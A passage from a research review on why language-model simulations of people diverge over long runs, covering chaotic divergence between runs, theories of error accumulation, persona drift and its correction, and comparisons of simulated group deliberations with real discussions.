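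In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same text. At first they differed only in the model's internal states, and this difference sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the runs produced different tokens. Each token became part of its run's input for all later steps, and the distance between the runs soon saturated.

An exponential curve fits this pattern badly. The estimated growth rate is negative while the texts match, then briefly large and positive, and the distance soon stops growing. Jaca and colleagues therefore also recorded the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before the two runs differ. A short time indicates a sensitive model, but the times varied widely between pairs of runs. The separation looked smoother when they compared the meanings of whole sentences, because a sentence combines many tokens.

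How much a more accurate starting description would help depends on how the initial difference develops. If it grows exponentially, halving it delays the split by only one doubling time. If the hidden difference instead stays roughly the same size until the model reaches a near-tie between two tokens, halving it would halve the chance of a split at each token and double the average wait, say from 100 tokens to 200. This second account is an inference from the jumps, and runs with progressively smaller changes could test it.

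Picking the same tokens didn't erase the hidden difference, because the altered prompt stayed in the input and the model consulted it again at every step. It does so through attention, the part of the network that lets the processing of one token draw on earlier ones. To check that attention carries the difference forward, Jaca and colleagues limited it to a window of the most recent tokens:

| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
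|---|---|
| One token | They never split, because nothing could carry the difference forward |
| Very few tokens | They split almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never split, because identical new text filled the window and pushed the altered prompt out |
| Large | They split consistently, but later |

A rollout of the hospital manager would normally keep her description in the model's context window throughout, including any mistake in it. A shorter window would eventually drop the mistake along with the rest of the description.

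The experiment on diverging runs used one small model, so the 90% figure may not hold for others. Jaca and colleagues did find in a second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, that some parts of the network enlarge small differences while others keep them small.

### Tokens that nearly went the other way

If a hidden difference matters only when it changes a token, the model should be most sensitive where its two leading tokens have almost equal scores. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested this on a simulated committee. Five agents, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model, spent 20 rounds discussing three ways to finance universal health coverage. Every message went into a shared transcript with the agent's numerical preferences among the options.

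The program again always chose the most likely token. At selected tokens, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the model's internal state by between 0.1% and 100% of its size, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the gap between the two most likely tokens was narrow, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the gap was wide. One trial in eight applied no push, as a check, so the narrow-gap rate slightly understates the effect. Pushes of at most 10% produced 142 of the 604 changes.

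The direction of the push also mattered. Pushes calculated to narrow the gap changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for equal pushes calculated to widen it. In a separate check limited to content words, 63% of the changes were to the model's second choice.

A change in wording does not always change the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but a preference or decision changed in only four, and three of those ended with a different final choice. These 15 were selected because their text had already changed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a small disturbance would change a committee's decision.

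All 16 undisturbed reruns reproduced every later message exactly. A simulation can therefore be repeatable when undisturbed and still reach a different conclusion after a small change.

### Positive exponents in a different loop

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) measured positive Lyapunov exponents in a model that feeds back a blend of all the possible tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities. Some recent reasoning methods work this way, whereas ordinary generation commits to one token at each step. A blend can change by any amount, however small, so a difference can grow smoothly without first changing which token is chosen. Jones also kept the prompt fixed and replaced the blend at each step, so the input never got longer.

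This loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on steering, a constant push added to the model's internal state. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. In a sample of chaotic settings for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the median exponent was 0.30 per step, a rate at which small differences double about every 2.3 steps. Large models can be chaotic too, as were 21% of the settings in one scan of a steered 70-billion-parameter model.

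This chaos can be invisible in the text, which may look like a stable loop. Along one line of temperatures, Jones found 182 chaotic settings, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps. In the strongest case, the model cycled through the same seven tokens while small differences doubled about every 7.6 steps. At the last of the seven, the probability of the most probable token varied between 0.235 and 0.254 and never repeated.

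Researchers have watched nearby generations diverge, but nobody has a reliable rate. Farid's review lists the divergence as measured, citing both Jaca and Jones, but Farid also writes there that the exponent for ordinary generation "has not been measured". Jaca and colleagues fitted exponents to curves that aren't exponential, and Jones measured a different system. An earlier "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", from *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), describes change from one layer of the network to the next, not from one token to the next.

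It isn't clear what the long-run exponent would mean here. The text grows at every step and never returns to an earlier state, so standard results about long-run behaviour don't apply directly, as Farid notes. A growth rate over a limited number of tokens would still make sense, and Farid proposes measuring one in models about the size of GPT-2.

Until then, it would be a mistake to borrow Jones's numbers. Jones asked a 7-billion-parameter model 4,000 multiplication questions in the ordinary way. The model scored 7.1 points lower on prompts where the blended loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for question difficulty.

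### Must reliability fall exponentially with length?

A simple argument suggests that long chains of reasoning are bound to fail. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability of making no errors is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. A rollout that covers years of thought would have almost no chance of avoiding an error.

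The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. Three theoretical papers from 2026 replace some of these assumptions with more careful ones.

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, starts from the model's advantage, which is the probability of the correct conclusion minus that of its negation, given the model's internal state. Liao assumes that each step multiplies the distinguishability of right and wrong paths by a factor η of at most some value below 1, which makes the advantage shrink exponentially. If it starts at ρ₀ and the reasoning becomes unreliable below τ, the longest reliable run is

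L* = ln(ρ₀/τ) / (−ln η)

For η = 0.99, ρ₀ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, that is about 219 steps.

The theorem's result depends almost entirely on the shrinking factor, which Liao presents as an idealization and doesn't derive. The theorem shows what would follow if reasoning lost information at every step, with no backtracking, resets or outside evidence. A model that can reread its own text doesn't obviously lose information in this way. If the first line of a proof establishes that a number is even, the model can still read that line 1,000 steps later, provided the text fits in its input.

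Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, begin from what looks like the opposite assumption, that differences grow. If each step multiplies an existing error by a and adds noise with variance σ², and the reasoning fails when the total variance reaches Ψ, the longest useful run is approximately

N* = ln(1 + Ψ(a² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln a)

This closely resembles the formula for the longest safe interval between weather observations. With a = 1.1 and a tolerance 100 times the noise variance, the limit is about 16 steps. Cutting the noise variance by 90% raises the limit only to about 28 steps.

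Differences can grow while information is lost. Two weather forecasts for a day six months ahead may disagree about every storm, yet neither is more informative about that day than the usual weather for the season. But a limit on length calculated from an assumed growth or decay rate is only as accurate as that rate, and the experiments with ordinary generation haven't established one.

According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), how error accumulates depends on the task. The accumulated error has an upper bound when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as in much computer code, but a lower bound when distant parts of the text depend on each other, as in free-form writing. A deliberation about closing a ward probably belongs with free-form writing, since a remark on day two may affect the decision on day 40.

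All three papers conclude that interrupting the run helps. In one of Liao's synthetic tasks, only one sequence of actions succeeds, and nothing signals progress along the way. With four possible actions and 12 steps, random guessing would take about 17 million attempts on average. If a signal confirmed every third step, four searches of about 64 attempts each would be enough. Majumdar likewise proves that occasional checks reduce accumulated error, but the proof assumes a checker that is never wrong, and nobody has such a checker for a person's deliberation.

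### When a model can repair its mistakes

The best reply to the exponential argument is that mistakes needn't be permanent. Suppose that at each step, a run on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a run on the wrong track has a fixed chance of getting back. The table gives the probability that the run is on the right track.

| Chance of repair per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
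|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

If a model has any fixed chance of repairing its mistakes, its reliability levels off instead of falling to zero. The level depends on the ratio of the mistake rate to the repair rate, so a model that makes frequent mistakes can still do well if it corrects them quickly.

*CTE-Bench* provides some evidence against the simple argument. The first error typically came by the third call. If every call carried the same risk of error, and every error made all the calls after it wrong, at most about 1% of scenarios would still be correct after 20 calls. But the best model got more than half of the later calls right. The early errors therefore didn't make everything after them wrong, though this doesn't prove that the model repaired them, since some probably affected only part of the simulated software.

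Jones found something similar with three reasoning models that solved 74–90% of a set of school mathematics problems. Jones ran each problem twice and changed only how the computer grouped the requests, which slightly alters the rounding. With ordinary sampling, the final answer changed in 132 of 768 cases, and in all 132 at least one run had reached its length limit. No answer changed in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits.

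That is encouraging, but the problems that finished in time were probably the easier ones. Jones raised one model's reasoning limit from 1,536 steps to 4,096 and tested it on 128 problems, and 17% of its sampled answers still changed. Different lines of reasoning can also reach the same correct answer to a school mathematics problem, whereas two rollouts of a hospital manager's reasoning have no such answer to reach, except perhaps her own settled view.

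A model that reasons for longer doesn't necessarily correct more of its errors, either. Farid gave 18 of these school problems to a 0.6-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, it reached the answer in 61% of cases. At 0.2, it did so in 28%, because it kept repeating the same step with small changes of wording until, in 13 cases, it reached the token limit. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a model can keep rechecking its work without making progress.

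The chance of repair may also fall the longer a run has been stuck. Farid found that when older models such as GPT-2 start repeating a phrase, each repetition makes the next one more likely, though the effect levels off after a few cycles. The fixed chance of repair in the table is therefore also a simplification.

Li, Wu and colleagues built a system called Halo to try to force the model to repair its reasoning. Halo estimates the accumulated uncertainty from how widely the model's attention is spread. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the model summarizes its reasoning, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Halo succeeded on 76.4% of tasks in RULER, a test of work with long inputs, about three times the rate of an earlier adaptive method. They also found that seven models did worse on hard mathematics when their search went too deep. The most capable of these, o1-mini,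 dates from 2024, so this finding is weak evidence about current systems.

Halo's derivation assumes that the reset brings the error close to zero. That seems too optimistic, because the model that made the mistake also writes the summary, and any mistake it fails to detect will carry over. In forecasting terms, Halo restarts the forecast from a tidier version of its own output, without a new observation.

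### From two runs to a person

These experiments measure divergence between runs of a model, and none of them compares a run with a human being. A simulated person could therefore score well on all of them without thinking anything like the real person.

The disturbances are also much smaller than the errors a simulation of a person would start with. If the prompt doesn't mention that the hospital manager once worked on the ward, the first sentence could already be different. The rollout might then have no hidden phase in which it still follows the one with the correct description.

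Sampling would also usually make the runs diverge early. Suppose that at each position one token has a 90% probability and a single alternative has the other 10%. Two independent runs then choose the same token at a given position 82% of the time, and at ten positions in a row only 14% of the time. When such runs first diverge mostly depends on the random draws, so it is more useful to check whether they reach the same decision.

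A changed decision in a simulation has to be compared with how often the real person changes their mind. If the real manager, asked about the ward again a month later with no new facts, gave a different answer one time in five, a faithful simulation of her should change its answer about as often. A simulation that always gave the same answer would be less accurate, but researchers could discover this only by questioning the manager herself repeatedly.

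## One simulated person over a long conversation

Several groups have given a model a persona, a written description of the person it should play, and scored whether it still behaved as described over a long conversation. They call a gradual departure from the persona "persona drift".

### 1,200 conversations with a simulated student

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had each of four language models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The persona description listed symptoms, such as losing things and interrupting people, as either frequent or occasional. Another model played the friend, with instructions to ask questions and keep to the topics of lectures, group work and homework. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker.

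Four model judges scored each conversation seven times, once after every four turns. Each time, they read only those four turns, without seeing the persona, and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The score was the sum of the judges' average ratings for each symptom, so it could range from 0 to 54.

In one sixth of the conversations, the student received no corrections. In the others, a program inserted a message before one of the student's replies and removed it afterwards. The message was either the full persona, a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, or an instruction from a monitoring model. The monitoring model compared each symptom's current rating with its rating in the first four turns, and wrote the instruction about the behaviours that had drifted.

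Leins and colleagues inserted the full persona and the reminder either on a fixed schedule (after the second, fourth and sixth scores) or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. They based that threshold on the ordinary variation between runs at the start. They tested the targeted instruction only with the threshold.

| Correction | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by | Total fall reduced by |
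|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | | |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% | 20% |
| Reminder, on detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% | 20% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% | 34% |
| Full persona, on detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% | 33% |
| Targeted instruction, on detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% | 61% |

The last column is a simple calculation from the average scores. It differs from the published percentages because those cover only the decline after the second score, when corrections could first take effect. The uncorrected student had already lost 8 points by then, and went on to lose another 12, or about 2.4 between one score and the next.

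Correcting on detected drift did no better overall than the fixed schedule and took more interventions, typically four or five with the full persona or the reminder, compared with three on the schedule. A threshold triggers a correction only after the student has slipped, although a different threshold might work better. Weather centres also correct on a fixed schedule, and they use observations to determine what each correction contains.

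### A decline in one direction

The average uncorrected score fell by 20 points, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 7.7 to 6.4. Chaos makes runs diverge, so this drift looks much more like model error, with each reply slightly less symptomatic than the persona calls for. The spread is imperfect evidence, because scores can't fall below zero and so have less room to differ near the bottom.

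In an earlier experiment by the same group, the runs did become less alike as they drifted, but their average still shifted. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models describe a workday over 18 turns. For personas with strong symptoms, the average score fell from 17.5 to 14.0 on a 36-point scale, and the standard deviation rose from 2.5 to 3.9.

Drift also appears without sampling noise. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds at temperature zero. The characters' personality scores moved away from their known values and toward those of the same model with no persona. The full conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the persona was still in the input at the end. Drift was worse when users asked for practical help,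 such as a recipe, than when they asked the characters about themselves. Larger models drifted less, though the largest still showed some drift.

Personas therefore seem to drift toward the model's ordinary manner. In *Stable Personas*, personas with few symptoms and models with no persona hardly changed. If this holds for other traits, a simulated hospital manager who is patient and agreeable should stay in character longer than one who is stubborn or easily bored, and we would learn little about the second by testing the first.

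The ordinary manner can also shift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of three models playing up to 275 characters each, and found a direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own workings moved them away from it. A long deliberation could easily contain both practical problems and that sort of reflection, so it's risky to assume it drifts the way a chat about school does.

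### Has the student changed, or only the conversation?

The judges see symptoms only when the conversation gives the student a chance to show them. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested how much this matters with five models and 18-reply conversations. At three points, they also copied the conversation and had the simulated student fill in a questionnaire about itself in the copy, so the questions couldn't influence the rest of the original conversation.

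In open conversation, the judges' score for simulated students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale, but the students' own ratings changed by only 0.1. The model could still report the persona accurately while showing less and less of it. When a script kept returning the conversation to lectures, group work and homework, the judges' score fell by 0.1, a decline 97% smaller than in open conversation.

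So the persona may have been intact all along, with fewer chances to appear as the conversation moved on. The script doesn't settle whether this happened, because it asked directly about situations in which symptoms tend to show. In the September experiment, the friend was told to stay on the same three topics and the score still fell steeply, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But a friend can keep talking about homework and still ask questions that give the persona no chance to show inattention.

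Someone relying on a simulated hospital manager would care about either problem. If the manager can still describe her caution perfectly on day 40 but no longer acts on it, her decisions will be wrong, and asking about her character won't reveal this.

### Corrections that hold without restoring

On the fixed schedule, the scores followed a sawtooth pattern. The average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals in which the full persona was repeated and fell by 5.2 points over those in which it wasn't. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep opening decline, but a rough calculation from the fitted slopes still gives a fall of about 4 points in each of the other intervals without a repeat. Reminders produced the same pattern, with the average falling by 0.6 points over intervals with a reminder and 4.8 points over those without.

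The error returned after every correction, as it does with a biased forecast model. In weather forecasting, a larger error gets a larger correction, but the repeated persona is the same text however far the student has drifted. Each repeat undid much less drift than built up before the next one.

The targeted instruction is closer to an innovation, the difference between an observation and the forecast, because the monitoring model started from the gap between the target and current rating for each symptom. The student's score fell from 26.6 to 18.9, with most of the drop occurring by the second score. After that, it fell only about 0.3 points per interval. The instructions kept the score roughly stable but never reversed the earlier drop, although their target was the first score.

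The 87% figure may also overstate how well the method works. The monitoring model used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so a student who mentioned a lost notebook at the right moment would gain points without becoming more like the persona in any other way. As with a corrected forecast, a fair check would need measurements that were not used in the correction. Leins and colleagues also didn't test separately whether the improvement came from the ratings, the recent conversation that the monitoring model read, or simply the use of an extra model.

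Data assimilation corrects a forecast toward observations of the real atmosphere, but this experiment corrected the simulated student toward its own first four turns, as rated by language models. No real student took part. If the simulated student began as a caricature, successful correction would preserve the caricature. The experiment therefore measures consistency, not likeness to a real student. In *Stable Personas*, five psychologists scored 20 of the generated texts and agreed closely with the language models used as judges. This shows that the models apply the questionnaire much as experts do, but it doesn't test likeness to real people, because the psychologists were also reading generated text.

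Some of the decline might be realistic. A real student might tell a friend about the lost notebook once and then talk about something else. If so, a correction that keeps every symptom visible for 28 turns makes the simulation less lifelike. To find out, someone would have to record students with ADHD in the same conversation and score their replies the same way.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated students' turns against what real students had said at the same points in tutoring sessions. According to Leins and colleagues, models given only a prompt did poorly on that test, and further training helped, but the models still had clear limits.

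### Why another experiment found that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful. In *Drift No More?*, they concluded that drift settles at a steady level and that reminders lower it. They tested three models on two tasks. In one, the model rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made requests that conflicted with them. In the other, it played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight.

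At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. Its average in the customer task was 6% to 12% lower with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7.

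To show that something pulls the divergence D back to its level, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(n+1) − D(n) = c + sD(n)

If the slope s is negative, high values tend to be followed by falls, and the steady level is −c/s. For the largest of the three models, in the rewriting task without reminders, c was 15.5 and s was −1.05, so the steady level was 14.8.

But pure noise also produces a slope near −1. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would, on average, be followed by a return to that average. Moving D(n) to the other side of the equation gives it a multiplier of 1 + s, where s is the slope. Here the multiplier is −0.05, so the next value hardly depends on the present one. The fit supports a stable average over a few turns, but it is weak evidence of a force that would bring a drifting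 model back. Another fit, for the smallest Llama model with reminders, has a slope of −2.44, which would imply swings that grow by 44% every turn, so eight turns are probably too few to estimate the slope.

The two experiments can both be right because they use different reference points. GPT-4.1 read everything the tested model had already written, so if the conversation had drifted, GPT-4.1's predictions could drift with it. Suppose a simulated student's symptom score falls from 27 to 8, and at every stage GPT-4.1 would continue the conversation with a score 3 points higher than the tested model's. The gap between the models stays at 3 points even though the student's score has fallen by 19. Leins and colleagues measured from the start of the conversation, so their method would show the full 19-point drop.

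Dongre and colleagues come close to measuring b, the error that one step adds in the simple error equation, because both models start each step from the same text. Leins and colleagues measure something closer to e(n), the accumulated error, but relative to the beginning of the run. The accumulated error can keep growing while b stays constant, as in the accumulating regime. GPT-4.1 also had the user's original goal in its context, which should have partly anchored its predictions.

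Leins and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, though they didn't test it. A booking agent keeps asking where the customer wants to fly, which brings the goal back into the conversation, whereas the student's friend never restates the persona. Leins and colleagues' own uncorrected runs also declined more slowly after the second score, so they might level off at some point after 28 turns. By then, however, the model might have returned to its ordinary manner.

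### Training a model to stay consistent

Some drift comes from the way a program presents the conversation to the models. When two models talk, each can confuse its own lines with the other's and begin to echo them. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the transcript for each speaker, marking that speaker's own lines as "self" and the rest as "partner". Luo and Laban asked the simulated person the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured how much the meaning of the answers had changed. The new labels reduced this drift in all three models tested, and human checkers found no echoing.

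In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) defined three measures of consistency, each scored by a judge model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one of them as the reward for each reply. The examples in the table apply the measures to the hospital manager.

| Measure | What it counts | Example of a failure |
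|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | The share of replies that fit the persona | The persona calls her cautious, but she closes the ward on a hunch |
| Line-to-line | The share of replies that contradict no earlier reply | The ward has 12 beds on day two and 20 on day nine |
| Question and answer | How often questions about her get the same answer from the conversation so far as from the persona | The persona has her distrust consultants, but by day nine her replies imply that she trusts them |

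The measures can give very different results. In casual conversation, the untrained Llama model almost never contradicted itself (99% line-to-line consistency), but more than a third of its replies didn't fit the person it was playing (62% prompt-to-line consistency).

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as a training reward and report that inconsistency fell by over 55%. The consistency score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for simulated mental health patients and 20.6% for simulated students. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. On average, the judge model agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward roughly matches people's judgements of consistency.

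Consistency is generally a better measure of a simulation's fidelity over a short period than a long one. Models that haven't been trained for consistency tend to act cured after a few turns of encouragement when they play patients with depression. Real patients don't recover that quickly, so consistency is a reasonable proxy for fidelity within a single conversation. In a long deliberation, however, the person is supposed to change. If the real manager opposes closing the ward until day 20, when she learns that its only anaesthetist is retiring, a faithful simulation will then contradict its earlier replies. Training for consistency would discourage this. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind.

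A persona description could leave out the simulated person's opinions and describe only how she forms them, for instance that she reconsiders when figures surprise her. The model could then change its view and stay in character. But the writer would have to know which of her traits will last for years, and can't know that at the start.

A simulation also has to change its mind about the same things as the manager, not just as often as she does. Suppose she holds many yes-or-no opinions, and each has a 5% chance per month of reversing permanently. After a year, she has reversed 46% of them. A simulation that never changes its mind would score perfectly on consistency and agree with her on 54%. One that reverses its opinions at her rate, but independently of her, would agree with her on only about 50%. Neither the simulation's persona nor its own earlier replies can show whether its changes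 match hers.

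## Simulated group discussions compared with real ones

In a simulated group, each speaker's words become part of the input for all the others, so one speaker's drift can spread. But groups are easier to check than individuals, because school boards, courts and citizens' panels leave transcripts and survey results that researchers can compare with a simulated discussion.

### Where models go when they talk to each other

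In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model arguing for and the other against. Some pairs were copies of the same model and others were different models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic to compare debates on different subjects.

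Debates between copies of the same model started in much the same region of this space, then moved toward a different region for each model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar places, so these regions look like attractors.

To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a separation score for each model. The score is the average squared distance from the model's end points to those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance from the model's end points to their own centre. They treated any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

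That threshold is too low. If W(A) and W(B) are the two models' spreads around their own centres, and D is the distance between the centres, the score works out as

1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A)

The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. A model can score 4 with no distance between the centres if its neighbour's spread is three times its own. A low score doesn't rule out separation either, because the spread adds up over 384 dimensions and two models could differ clearly in only a few of them. The repeated runs are better evidence for the attractors than the scores are.

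When two different models debated, they usually ended closer together than when each debated a copy of itself, by 23.6% on average. Some models moved toward their partners more than others did. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would with its own copy and 1 means it ended where its partner would with the partner's own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

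The order of the models is probably more informative than the pull values. Variation between runs can produce a positive pull on its own, because a chance error in the estimate of a model's typical end point affects both the distance the model seems to have moved and the direction toward its partner. If the variance between runs equals the squared distance between two models' typical end points, a partner with no influence would appear to have a pull of about 0.33.

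A better-known attractor appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely and analysed the words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. In 90–100% of interactions, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language, and by turn 30 most had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. (The 90–100% figure applies only to the early turn to philosophy, though later accounts sometimes attach it to the whole sequence.)

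The model reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions even in automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, including harmful ones. But when the copies could end the conversation, they typically stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. Tests of only short conversations would have missed this pattern. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, much as a framing could pass from copy to copy in HCH.

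A weather model left to run also moves toward its own climate but still produces different weather from day to day, just as the debates still varied by topic within each model's region. Spiritual bliss is closer to what happened to Pangu-Weather, which settled into one unchanging state. Forecasters can subtract a model's average drift from its forecasts, but nobody can correct a transcript this way to recover what the speakers should have said.

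It also matters whether simulated speakers converge in style or in their conclusions. Grok's debaters ended with similar-sounding text but kept opposite positions. Only a comparison with people's conclusions can show whether the simulated ones go wrong.

### Four people and their digital twins

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATE*, collected human discussions to compare with simulated ones. They put 2,832 people in the United States into 708 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated the statement again. The data set contains more than 30,000 messages.

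The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant from the person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post. The benchmark allows comparisons at three levels:

- **Messages:** does the twin express the same position as the person did at that point?
- **Individuals:** does the twin's opinion change as the person's did?
- **Groups:** do the members' opinions move together or apart by the right amount?

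Chuang and colleagues report results for messages and groups, and leave individuals to later work.

Each twin took two message-level tests. In the first, the twin read what the real people had said and wrote only the next message. In the second, the twins produced the whole discussion after the first posts. Every model did worse in the second test. GPT-5 mini, the best on the main set of topics, had an average error of 1.04 points in the first test and 1.28 in the second. Most of the error was therefore present in a single step, though three short rounds gave it little time to grow.

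At the group level, the twins agreed with each other too readily. Their spread of opinion shrank substantially, while the spread within human groups hardly changed on average, in either public posts or private ratings.

This comparison used seven topics with an established scientific answer, such as whether the position of the planets at your birth can influence your personality. A model that has learned the answer may abandon a mistaken persona as a result, and all four twins have learned the same answer. The test shows less clearly how strongly the twins would converge on a question of values.

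### What training on human discussions improved

Chuang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the human messages. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce the person's next message, and direct preference optimization to teach it to prefer that message to its own. The table shows the average error in the position expressed, in points on the same scale.

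| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, next message | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| New groups, whole discussion | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| New topics, next message | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| New topics, whole discussion | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.36 |

Both kinds of training also brought the twins' convergence much closer to that of human groups, even though the model was trained only on single messages. This is encouraging for simulating long discussions, because single replies are far easier to collect than records of long deliberations.

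The gains didn't always extend to new groups, where supervised fine-tuning cut the next-message error by 0.25 points but left the whole-discussion error unchanged. Preference optimization did better, but models trained with it still wrote much longer messages than people did. Chuang and colleagues report that people and twins still changed their opinions differently after training.

A simulation can also match the spread of opinions in a group while getting individual members' opinions wrong. If two members of a hospital board favour closing a ward and two oppose it, a simulation that swaps all four positions has the right spread but is wrong about every member. The missing individual-level results matter because they would show such errors.

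### Changing their minds without listening

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people who change their minds during a discussion do so because somebody persuaded them. They used six recent models to play Korean citizens. Each group had six agents, three on each side of a policy question, who spoke once in each of three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

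The researchers then repeated the experiment with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as before. Asking the agents again without any discussion changed 16% of answers in the main model. When an agent began by restating its position in one line, it became much less likely to change sides later.

The starting balance of opinion also mattered little. On six of seven questions, simulated groups ended with similar splits whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly divided. So the agents seem to have been moving toward the model's own answer rather than responding to each other. On five of the seven questions, the split among real Koreans fell outside the range of the groups' final splits.

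*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of discussion. The study ran 25 agents for ten rounds on four contested political questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared each group with the same agents working alone. The agents working alone lost 44% of their variance in opinion on average, with nearly all of the loss occurring by the second round. The groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on which agents could read which others. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still had a position ended on the same side.

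These results are compatible. In both experiments much of the change happened without any contact, and Fadel and colleagues allowed contact for longer and among more participants. Their topics had no correct answer, so knowledge of the facts can't explain the convergence. But we can't tell from either finding what 25 people would have done.

Jang and colleagues compared their simulation with a real discussion, the 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and answers again. They built agents from the first-survey records of 498 respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions later changed. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments, not to predict what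 a public would decide. That seems right to me only if someone then checks the arguments, because how good a discussion looks is weak evidence of anything else about it. In their main model, groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which some did.

### Simulated boards and courts

Deliberations in public bodies last longer and end in decisions. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned Zoom recordings of such meetings into transcripts that name each speaker. The transcripts total about 1.72 million words and cover 10 hearings of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 32 meetings of a school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, and 80 meetings of the Waipā District Council in New Zealand. They trained three large models to play the participants, with and without tags for what a speaker is doing,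 such as proposing a motion.

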